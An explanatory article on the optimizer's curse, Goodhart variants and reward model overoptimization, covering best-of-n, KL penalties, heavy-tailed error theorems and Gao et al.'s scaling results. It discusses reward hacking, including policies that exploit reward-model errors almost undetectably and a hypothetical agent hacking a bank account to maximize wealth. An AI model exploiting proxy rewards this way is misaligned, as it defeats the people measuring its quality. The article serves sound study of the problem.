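# Regressional Goodhart, the optimizer's curse and reward model overoptimization

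## Why does the option with the best score usually disappoint?

When someone ranks options by imperfect estimates and picks the top one, the chosen option is on average worth less than its estimate, even if none of the estimates is biased. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in their 2006 paper of the same name. They had business decisions in mind, where an analyst estimates the value of several investments and recommends the one with the highest estimate. The same arithmetic applies to a college that admits students by exam score or a website that keeps whichever page design did best in a trial.

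AI researchers call this effect regressional Goodhart. Selecting for a proxy also selects for the error in the proxy. This matters because developers train language models to score well on a "reward model", a learned scorer that only approximates what people want. If training pushes the score far enough, the true quality of the answers can start to fall, which researchers call overoptimization. The optimizer's curse is the simplest way such a score can go wrong, and on its own it is milder than its name suggests.

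U is the proxy score, the measurable quantity that someone optimizes. V is the true value, what that person wants. X is the error in the proxy, so U = V + X.

### Unbiased estimates, biased maximum

Smith and Winkler's first example has three options, each worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates each one with an independent, normally distributed error of mean zero and standard deviation one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an analyst who always recommends the top option overestimates its value by 0.85 on average. This expected disappointment grows with the number of options, but at a diminishing rate. It is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

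An unbiased estimate is right on average for an option chosen before anyone sees the estimates. Picking the option with the highest estimate favors options whose estimates happen to be too high. Underestimated options tend not to be picked, so nobody benefits from their being better than expected.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces the example and gives a proof that takes two lines. Call the top-scoring option T and the truly best option B. T scores at least as high as B, and B is worth at least as much as T, so

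U(T) − V(T) ≥ U(T) − V(B) ≥ U(B) − V(B).

The last expression is the error on B. Since B is the best option whatever the estimates turn out to be, that error averages zero. The first expression, the disappointment, must therefore average zero or more. The argument doesn't require normal distributions or independent errors.

Three equal options are the worst case, because even perfect estimates could not tell them apart. If the true values are −1, 0 and +1 instead, the analyst picks the right one 73% of the time. The original article put the expected disappointment in this case at 0.22 because of a simulation error, and Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction* raised it to 0.54. The wrong numbers still circulate (Ben-Haim's notes reprint them), and they exaggerate how quickly the curse fades as the true values spread apart. At a spacing of 2, the analyst is right 92% of the time, but the chosen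 option still falls short of its estimate by 0.21 on average.

Correlation between the errors also has a large effect. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the top estimate is too high on average. If the errors always move together, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the average disappointment is zero. An oil company comparing ways to develop one field is closer to the second situation, because all its estimates depend on the same guess about how much oil is there. That guess may be badly wrong, but choosing the option with the highest estimate adds little to the error.

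### How much of a high score to believe

In practice the options differ in value, and a high score is partly earned. If V and X are independent and both follow normal distributions, there is an exact formula for the expected true value of an option with score u:

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this result as its model of regressional Goodhart. The fraction at the end is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in value. If the error varies as much as the value does, the fraction is one half, and only half of any lead over the average is real. The formula holds because, for normal variables, the best prediction of V from U is a straight line whose slope is the covariance of V and U divided by the variance of U. Here that covariance equals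 Var(V).

Now suppose someone draws 100 options, with both means 0 and both variances 1, and keeps the one with the highest score. The scores have variance 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, which puts the winning score at 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Half of that is real. The winner is worth about 1.77, while the best option in the pool is worth about 2.51. The same calculation for other pool sizes gives:

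| Options drawn | Winner's score (U) | Winner's true value (V) | Best value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The true value and the gap between it and the score both grow down the table. Under these assumptions, a higher score always means a higher expected true value, so searching harder always helps, even though part of the effort is wasted on selecting for error. This conclusion depends on the normal distributions and can fail if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that it produces extreme values far more often than a normal distribution does.

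### Is the disappointment harmless?

One objection is that the shortfall doesn't matter if the top-scoring option was still the best bet. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes roughly this point in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). He says the curse lies in an over-optimistic estimate and does not mean that the optimizer is deciding badly.

The objection is right about the ranking when every option has equal noise, because the formula then shrinks every score toward the same average by the same factor, which preserves the order. But *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a study of business experiments, separates two quantities that the objection treats as one. The overestimate is the winner's score minus its true value, and the regret is the true value of the best available option minus that of the winner. In the 100-option example, the overestimate is 1.77 and the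 regret is 0.73. Shrinking the scores would remove the overestimate but leave the regret unchanged, because regret depends only on which option someone picks.

The overestimate still matters when the decision is whether to act at all. Berman and colleagues describe a firm with a well-tuned default that must judge whether a challenger's improvement justifies the cost of switching. If switching costs 2.5 in the example, the winner's score of 3.55 makes it look worthwhile, but the true value of 1.77 means a loss. Berman and colleagues also warn that removing the bias usually makes the estimate more variable, sometimes so variable that the firm can no longer tell whether the challenger beats the default.

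When some scores are noisier than others, the option with the highest score may not have the highest expected true value. Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One option scores 3 with noise variance 3, and another scores 2 with noise variance 0.5. The expected true value is 3 × 1/(1 + 3) = 0.75 for the first option and 2 × 1/(1 + 0.5) = 1.33 for the second, so the second is the better choice despite its lower score.

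This happens often, because noisy options take most of the top places in any ranking. With 50 options of each kind, the best score among the noisy ones averages about 4.50, but the option with that score is worth only about 1.12 on average. The best score among the precise ones averages 2.75, and that option is worth 1.84. Anyone who picks by raw score will therefore usually take the noisy option and get over a third less value than the best-scoring precise option would have given.

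Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to rank options by these corrected figures. Each figure is a posterior mean, the expected true value given the score and a prior, which is a belief, formed before any measurement, about how true values are spread. A commenter on Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) made up a test with ten boxes of gold coins. One box was accurately labeled 50. The other nine each held 45 coins, but their labels had large random errors, and the highest read 60.

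If the prior is right, the posterior mean needs no further adjustment for the number of options. In the worked example, a score of 3.55 implies a value of 1.77 whether it was the best of 100 or the only one drawn. But this depends heavily on the prior being right, and Ben-Haim makes the natural objection that someone has to get these distributions from somewhere. A firm with records of a thousand past trials can estimate them. It is much less clear whether anyone could do so for human values.

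### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This covers many different failures, which the AI alignment theorist Scott Garrabrant sorted into four mechanisms in a 2017 forum post. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) developed the scheme further. Basketball has an example of each mechanism, with height as the proxy and playing ability as the goal.

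- Regressional: selecting for the proxy also selects for the error in it. Height helps, but the best player at the time of the post stood only 6 feet 3 inches, and a random seven-footer would probably not match him.
- Extremal: selection reaches extreme cases where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
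- Causal: someone raises the proxy by a route that does not pass through the goal. A coach who notices that tall players do well puts the team in high-heeled shoes, and gets slower players with more foot injuries.
- Adversarial: other people learn which proxy counts and manipulate it. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

Simply picking the highest-scoring option from a list can produce both regressional and extremal Goodhart. In the regressional case, the error is the same sort of noise everywhere, and a high score contains more of it than usual. In the extremal case, the relation between score and value changes where scores are high.

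Garrabrant's post describes the regressional variant as by far the most benign of the four. Manheim and Garrabrant call it "the most fundamental" and say it cannot be avoided. Both descriptions fit the Gaussian formula. The slope is below one whenever the proxy has any error, so some shortfall is unavoidable, but it is also above zero, so the shortfall never cancels the whole gain.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the regressional variant "isn't Goodhart". If players' average ability keeps rising with height, then height was an imperfect measure of ability before anyone selected on it and is no worse afterwards. On this view, the regressional variant is just the trivial fact that imperfect measurement gives imperfect results, and Goodhart's law should be about failures beyond that. Manheim replied in the comments that the 2018 paper had drawn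 a clearer link to the way "tails come apart", meaning that the top scorers on one of two correlated measures are rarely the top scorers on the other.

The worked example partly supports both sides. The correlation between score and true value is 0.71 across all options but drops to about 0.30 among the top 1% by score, so the score is a poor guide within the group from which the winner is chosen. Yet the line that predicts V from U is unchanged, and the post explicitly treats this kind of drop in correlation as irrelevant. The objection seems fair as a point about naming. In practice, it means that regressional Goodhart with well-behaved noise cannot by itself explain a true value that falls while the score rises.

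### Reward models, best-of-n and KL divergence

In language models, the proxy score usually comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the basic method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences, typically by asking people which of two answers to a prompt is better, and train a reward model on those comparisons. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, which is higher for answers that people would probably prefer. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

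The reward model's score is U, and what people would want on full consideration is V. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and says this is why developers have to restrain the optimization. Unlike the error in the analyst's estimates, a reward model's error is a fixed feature of the trained network. If the model overrates long answers, it will overrate the same long answer every time, so averaging repeated scores of that answer won't reduce the error.

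Best-of-n is a simpler way to use a reward model and requires no further training. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the user or developer keeps the one with the highest score. This is almost the same as the 100-option example, with the answers as the options.

Researchers compare light and heavy optimization by measuring how far the optimized model has moved from the starting one, usually with Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the optimized model gives, they divide its probability under that model by its probability under the starting model, then average the logarithms of these ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two identical models have a divergence of zero.

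For best-of-n the calculation is short. Suppose an answer outscores a fraction F of everything the starting model would write. Keeping the best of n makes that answer n·Fⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before, and averaging the logarithm over the kept answers gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Best-of-100 therefore comes to about 3.6 nats. Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000, which is still only about 10 nats, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of n. The formula assumes that the model almost never gives the same answer twice. If a prompt has just two equally likely answers, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.7 nats, however large n gets. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the formula with the exact divergence in hand-picked cases and shows the exact divergence levelling off in this way.

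### The curse in self-improving systems

A recent application involves language models that improve their own instructions. The system proposes several rewrites, scores each on a small set of test questions, keeps the best if it beats the current version, and repeats. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, treat this as selection on a noisy score. In their model V is the true effect of a rewrite and X the luck of the test questions. If K rewrites compete on a fresh set of questions, the measured gain of the best one overstates its true gain on average by

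κ · Var(X) / √(Var(V) + Var(X)),

where κ is the average maximum of K standard normal draws, about 1.03 for the four rewrites they used. (With 100 options and both variances 1, the same expression gives the 1.77 of the earlier example.)

Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 questions that the loop never used, to measure their true effects. The tasks were sorting questions by type, sorting banking queries and solving school mathematics problems. In runs whose design they had fixed in advance, with small Qwen models, the final score on a 16-question selection set exceeded accuracy on the unused questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. When loops with 16 questions started from instructions that were already competent, their scores rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while accuracy on the unused questions changed by −2.2 and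 0.0 points.

Published tools have the same problem. GEPA, a program that evolves a model's instructions, selected instructions by their scores on 16 validation questions. On one task, the score rose by 38.8 points when the real improvement was 19.2. On the banking task, it rose by 18.8 points when the real improvement was about 1.2.

In Hu and Tang's model, such a loop can get worse while its reported scores keep rising. This can happen if most rewrites are slightly harmful and the test set is too small to reveal the harm, because each rewrite that scores well by luck then replaces a better predecessor. Their early runs seemed to show this kind of loss on the banking task. The later, pre-planned runs did not confirm it, ending 0.6 points below the start with an uncertainty of 0.7.

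The Bayesian correction helped less than the theory suggests it might. Hu and Tang built an acceptance rule from posterior means, with a prior taken from pilot runs. Over whole runs, it ended about 2 points behind the naive rule of keeping whatever scored better (p = 0.06). The theory applies to one decision on fresh questions, whereas these loops reuse the same questions for many rounds, and some of the pilot priors were based on very little data. Hu and Tang also tested only rewritten instructions and proposing models of up to 27 billion parameters, so larger systems that rewrite code or tools may behave differently.

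A simpler remedy worked better for reporting the gain accurately. Scoring the first and current instructions on 64 questions that were not used for selection removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is still about as large as the gains these loops usually make, and Hu and Tang estimate that reliably measuring an improvement of a few points would take several hundred questions.

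## When does selecting on error do harm and not only disappoint?

With normally distributed error, options with higher scores are still worth more on average, so selecting harder keeps improving the expected result. With other kinds of error, options with higher scores may not be worth more on average. Whether they are usually depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly extreme errors become rare.

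Suppose V is standard normal, and X exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x ≥ 1. X then exceeds 10 once in 100 draws, while V does so about once in 10²³ draws. A very high score is therefore almost certainly due to error. The table shows the average true value of options that score above a threshold, with normal error of variance 1 for comparison.

| Score above | True value with 1/x² error | True value with normal error |
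|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 5.10 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 50.01 |

Mild selection helps in both columns. With the 1/x² error, though, most of the benefit is gone by a score of 10, and finding an option that high takes only about 100 draws, compared with more than a trillion with normal error.

When error is heavy-tailed, an option's true value has little effect on whether it passes a threshold. To pass a threshold of 10, an option worth 2 needs an error above 8, and an option worth 0 needs an error above 10. The better option is about 80 million times as likely to get the error it needs under the normal distribution, but only 1.56 times as likely under the 1/x² tail.

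### Two theorems about thresholds

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both patterns in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call X heavy-tailed if P(X > x) shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(sx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every s > 0.

Kwa and colleagues' theorem for heavy tails assumes that V and X are independent and that V has a finite average. X must be "subexponential", a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, which means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. V must also have a clearly lighter tail than X: for some p > 1, tᵖ · P(V > t)/P(X > t) must go to zero as t grows. Under these conditions, E[V | U ≥ t] falls back to E[V] as t grows. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, although it is no worse than not selecting at all.

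The theorem for light tails also assumes that V and X are independent. If V has a finite mean and no upper bound, and P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, as it does for normal error, then E[V | U > t] grows without limit. Neither theorem covers exponential error, because that ratio stays constant.

### What a KL penalty cannot rule out

Developers who train a model against a reward model usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They maximize E[U] − β · KL, where β sets the penalty per nat of KL divergence. The penalty is meant to keep the model close enough to its starting point that it cannot exploit the reward model's errors very much, but Kwa and colleagues prove that it can still do so when those errors are heavy-tailed.

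Take the 1/x² tail again. Answers with an error above 1,000 make up one in a million of the starting model's answers. Now raise their share to 1%, multiplying the probability of each by the same factor, and scale all other answers down slightly. Errors above 1,000 average 2,000, so the mean score rises by about 0.01 × 2,000 = 20. The divergence is 0.01 · log(10,000) + 0.99 · log(0.99), or about 0.08 nats. Rarer and larger errors give the same gain for less:

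| Error above | Old share | New share | Gain in mean score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 20 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01% | 20 | 0.001 |
| 10,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.0001% | 20 | 0.00002 |

The new share in each row is a hundredth of the one in the row before, while the logarithm of the probability ratio rises only from 9 to 14 to 18. A policy (a rule for choosing answers, such as a trained model) can therefore have an arbitrarily high mean score and an arbitrarily small divergence at the same time. But with standard normal error, raising the mean by 20 would require a divergence of at least 200 nats.

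Meanwhile, true value barely changes. If V is light-tailed, a small divergence allows only a small change in its average. For a standard normal V, the average can change by at most √(2 · KL), which is about 0.05 in the second row. This step does not require V and X to be independent, so the result is more general than the threshold theorems.

But the theorem shows only that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and divergence would both keep growing, in which case true value could also rise. Training also works from sampled answers, and an answer with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ will hardly ever appear in a sample. If training did find such a policy, it might be hard to notice. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a 2024 forum post on the same result, points out that the policy would match the starting model almost all the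 time.

The post suggests either keeping the score within fixed bounds or capping how much more likely any answer can become. Best-of-n already has such a cap, since it makes no answer more than n times as likely. Best-of-100 could raise the one-in-a-million answers to at most one in 10,000. Best-of-n can still lose the benefit of selection, as in the first table, but it cannot reach an enormous mean score with almost no divergence.

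Another option is to penalize large probability ratios more heavily. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the ratio, whereas KL averages its logarithm. In the example, the order-2 version is about 4.6 nats in every row, so rarer errors no longer incur a smaller penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence bounds the gain in score for a class of heavy tails that includes e^(−√x) but not power laws such as 1/x². Bounding the score also doesn't establish whether true value improves.

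### Are reward models' errors heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens each, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by a Llama chat model. The small model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous because one plot had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, while a standard estimate of tail thickness was consistent with a light one.

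They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but was extremely improbable under the Llama model. Producing it 1% of the time would raise the mean score by only about 0.02 while adding 13 nats of KL divergence, whereas the theorem describes large gains for very little divergence.

This evidence is reassuring but limited. It dates from 2024 and covers two small models, and the search reached only a tiny fraction of possible texts. It also concerns the tail of the score U, and a light-tailed score suggests but does not prove a light-tailed error. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. To study heavy tails in training, they had to create them by raising scores to the sixth power or higher.

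Heavier tails are easier to imagine when the score comes from the outside world. The 2024 forum post gives the example of an agent trained to maximize its expected wealth. Its best policy might include a tiny chance of hacking its bank account to add an absurdly large sum.

### Weak and strong Goodhart

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the correlation between score and true value among the top scorers. They call Goodhart's law weak when this correlation vanishes and further selection is useless, and strong when it turns negative and further selection does harm.

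Exponential error gives the weak version if V is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An exponential variable is memoryless, so however much error an option needed to pass the threshold, its error exceeds that amount by the same margin on average. Beyond a certain threshold, a higher score is therefore no further evidence of higher value, and average true value stays level.

Power-law error gives the strong version. With the 1/x² tail, an option worth 0 needs an error above 100 to pass a threshold of 100, and errors above 100 average 200, so its average score when it passes is 200. An option worth 1 needs an error above 99, and those errors average 198, so its average score is 199. Among the options that pass, the better ones therefore score slightly lower on average. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the options that pass first increases and then falls back to its starting level.

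Selecting on a proxy can do worse on average than picking at random only if the proxy's error depends on the option's true value. When the error is independent of value, a more valuable option needs a smaller error in its favor to pass any given threshold, so selection never favors the worse options.

### When the error depends on value

Real errors probably depend on the true value. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas, 2023) presented an earlier version of the threshold theorems on LessWrong. A reader's review objected that independent random noise is the wrong model of error. A proxy usually works in the ordinary situations that led people to choose it and fails elsewhere. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world full of lifelike dummies. An expert may judge ordinary research proposals well and still be fooled by one written with superhuman skill at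 manipulation. Replying to a different commenter, a coauthor explained that they assumed independence because they wanted to study regressional Goodhart, and called extremal Goodhart more important overall.

The objection is strong, and a counterexample in the later paper by Kwa and colleagues supports it. Let the true value V be standard normal. For V between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4, and everywhere else it is zero. This error is light-tailed and unbiased at every level of value. But nearly all the highest scores come from the noisy middle group, so the average true value of the top scorers approaches 1 as the cutoff rises. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the options in that group worth nearly 1 need the least error to score highly.) If the same noise applied to every option, that average would grow without limit, so removing the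 error from the best options makes selection worse.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme case. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of value, but its tail is thicker for worse options. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the options that pass goes to minus infinity.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and work out two cases. In one, V and X are jointly normal, with covariance c. For a high threshold t, the average true value of the options that pass is approximately

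t · (Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c).

If V varies more than X, the fraction is positive and true value rises without limit. The correlation between score and value among the options that pass still goes to zero, continuing the drop seen earlier among the top 1% of scorers. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination benign because raising the bar keeps improving the selected group.

The condition on the variances matters. With Var(V) = 1, Var(X) = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so each extra point on the threshold lowers true value by a quarter of a point. Such a proxy would correlate negatively with the goal from the start, so anyone able to check a random sample could discover the problem before optimizing.

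In the other case, neither the average size of the error nor its tail alone is enough to predict the harm. True value V follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and error X has a power-law tail but tends to be largest where V is small. With a 1/x² tail, options that score above 100 are worth about 0.0001 on average. A lighter power-law tail makes true value fall faster in this case, so how error depends on value can matter more than how thick the tail is.

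The two papers use the same words differently:

| Term | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Not used separately | Correlation vanishes, but true value rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Correlation among top scorers vanishes | True value stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Correlation among top scorers turns negative | True value falls to its minimum |

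When a light-tailed goal is measured with independent power-law error, selecting too hard loses earlier gains, which makes this strong Goodhart in the 2024 sense. It is only weak Goodhart in the 2025 sense, because true value returns to its average, not its minimum.

### Predicting harm at finite n

All these theorems describe what happens as selection becomes unlimited, whereas anyone using best-of-n stops at some finite n. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, ask whether measurements can predict harm within that range. They rank a model's answers to a prompt by score, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and write Q(u) for the average true value at rank u. The average true value of best-of-n is then

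∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du.

The weight n · uⁿ⁻¹ is concentrated near the top. At n = 64, about half of it falls on the top 1% of answers. Best-of-n can get worse as n grows only if Q decreases somewhere. A flaw confined to the top 1% has little effect until n approaches 100.

Their simulations show that knowing whether error is heavy-tailed or light-tailed is not enough to predict whether selection will do harm at a given n. They used errors from Student's t distribution, whose tails are always heavy but become thinner as the degrees of freedom rise. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the true value of the selected answer began to fall before n = 512. With 30, it was still rising at 512, although the theory guarantees an eventual fall. Even with normal error, which is light-tailed, best-of-n did worse than picking at random when the error's variance was greatest for the worst answers.

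Gui and colleagues studied real reward models using public data with 32 answers per prompt, where an automatic check had already established which answers were correct. The data covered 13 reward models on five tasks, or 65 combinations. In six of these, all involving writing code, answers in the top eighth by score were correct less often than the average answer. Eurus did best at n = 2 and lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by n = 32. Three other reward models reduced accuracy as soon as there was any selection. One of them, a 7-billion-parameter Starling model like the one whose scores had looked mostly light-tailed in 2024, lost 16.5 points.

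Gui and colleagues then measured the top of the curve on half of each dataset and used it to predict where limiting n would help on the other half. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the prediction scored 0.983. Ordinary rank accuracy, roughly how often a reward model puts the better of two answers first, scored 0.972, too close to tell from the data which predictor was better. Limiting n was useful in only 9 of 130 tests. In the six bad combinations, it recovered about 9 points of accuracy.

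The spread of the top scores, measured without knowing which answers were correct, predicted poorly, at 0.355. This casts some doubt on methods that infer the danger from scores alone. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) propose one such method in *Best-of-Tails*, which estimates the tail for each prompt and selects more cautiously when it is heavy. They found that the tail varied widely across 500 prompts, but they call a tail "heavy" when many answers crowd near the maximum score. Gui and colleagues could not compare the method directly, because the public data lacked the information it needs. Their own measure requires knowing which answers are correct, and a pool of 32 answers cannot rule out a downturn at larger n.

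## What happens when a language model is optimized against a reward model?

When developers optimize a language model against a learned reward model, the true quality of its answers usually rises and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps climbing. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurement of this pattern in 2022, and most later experiments borrow their design.

### A simulated judge

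Tracing the whole curve with human judges would take an enormous number of judgments, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a gold reward model, a fixed network whose score counts as the true value V. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. A language model wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues held out 10% of them for testing.

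They used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-n picked these answers:

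| n | Answer chosen | Proxy score (U) | Gold score (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | A remark about stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score jumps around on a single prompt. Averaged over many prompts, it follows a smooth hump.

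### Two fitted curves

Let d = √KL, and let V be the average gold score, shifted so that the starting model scores zero. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit their data:

- Best-of-n: V = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: V = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model. (This β is unrelated to the penalty weight β used earlier.) Broadly, α sets how much true value the optimization gains early on, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downward.

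The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a height of β exp(α/β − 1).

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that α = 0.6 and β = 0.12 for best-of-n. The gain peaks at 0.75 when d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. Under this law, the gain falls slowly as n increases further. It is still 0.70 at n = 60,000 and reaches zero only at d = 5, which takes about 200 billion answers.

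The reinforcement learning peak is much more sensitive to the coefficients. Raising α/β from 3 to 4 multiplies the peak's d by 2.7 and its KL by 7.4.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This is better evidence than a formula fitted after all the data were in, although the test reached only about 30% further in d. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support because they picked it after trying several alternatives. It also probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which eventually grew roughly in proportion to d.

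### What shifts the peak

Larger reward models did better. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the parameter count, with β falling as the count rose. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for every size and only β changed. Gao and colleagues could use these trends to predict the peak gold score for a reward model of a given size.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

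Overoptimization was similar in the two sizes of language model tested. The 6-billion-parameter model started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger model to exploit the reward model faster, and they could not rule out a trend from only two sizes.

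Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score. Some of the change it makes to a model doesn't affect the score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Their gold scores looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

### The KL penalty acted like early stopping

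A KL penalty is the usual defense against overoptimization, but the theory of heavy-tailed error gives one reason to doubt it. Gao and colleagues tried several penalty strengths with a reward model and a language model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence from the initial model, the gold score was the same for every penalty strength. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have. It also raised the proxy score at any given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

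They warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also limits how far each update can move the model, so even the runs without a penalty were somewhat constrained. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concludes that some limit on KL divergence matters, but that an explicit penalty and early stopping probably work about equally well. Either way, a developer has to know where to stop and can't tell from the proxy score.

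*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found a similar weakness in the KL penalty, which kept the gold score rising only while the model stayed close to its starting point. An alternative method estimated which answers the reward model's training data covered and kept the language model to those answers. It avoided overoptimization even when the model moved further from its starting point, which suggests that this distance is only a rough guide to where a reward model is reliable.

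### Why does the true value fall?

Regressional Goodhart alone cannot explain the fall if V is normal and the error is independent of V and either normal or confined to a narrow range. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that either the error did not meet these assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect contributed.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" interprets β as mostly measuring extremal Goodhart. A reward model learns from the starting model's answers, and optimization produces answers increasingly unlike them. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that length is good and keep rewarding it after extra length stops helping. In this interpretation, regressional Goodhart appears as the difference between the slope of the proxy score and α, since part of every early gain in proxy score is noise.

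This is an interpretation of the curves, and Gao and colleagues did not test it separately. Independent heavy-tailed error can also make true value rise and then fall, but only back to its starting level. The best-of-n formula goes below that level beyond d = α/β, but it was fitted mostly near the peak, so it is weak evidence about what happens that far out.

### Retraining the reward model

If unfamiliar answers cause the fall, then collecting new comparisons on those answers and retraining the reward model should help. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict by how much. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

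V = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The predicted benefit of retraining is therefore βd log k. Retraining does not change the α term, so it would not reduce regressional Goodhart. Gao and colleagues did not measure this benefit. The formula assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It must fail once the rounds become short enough.

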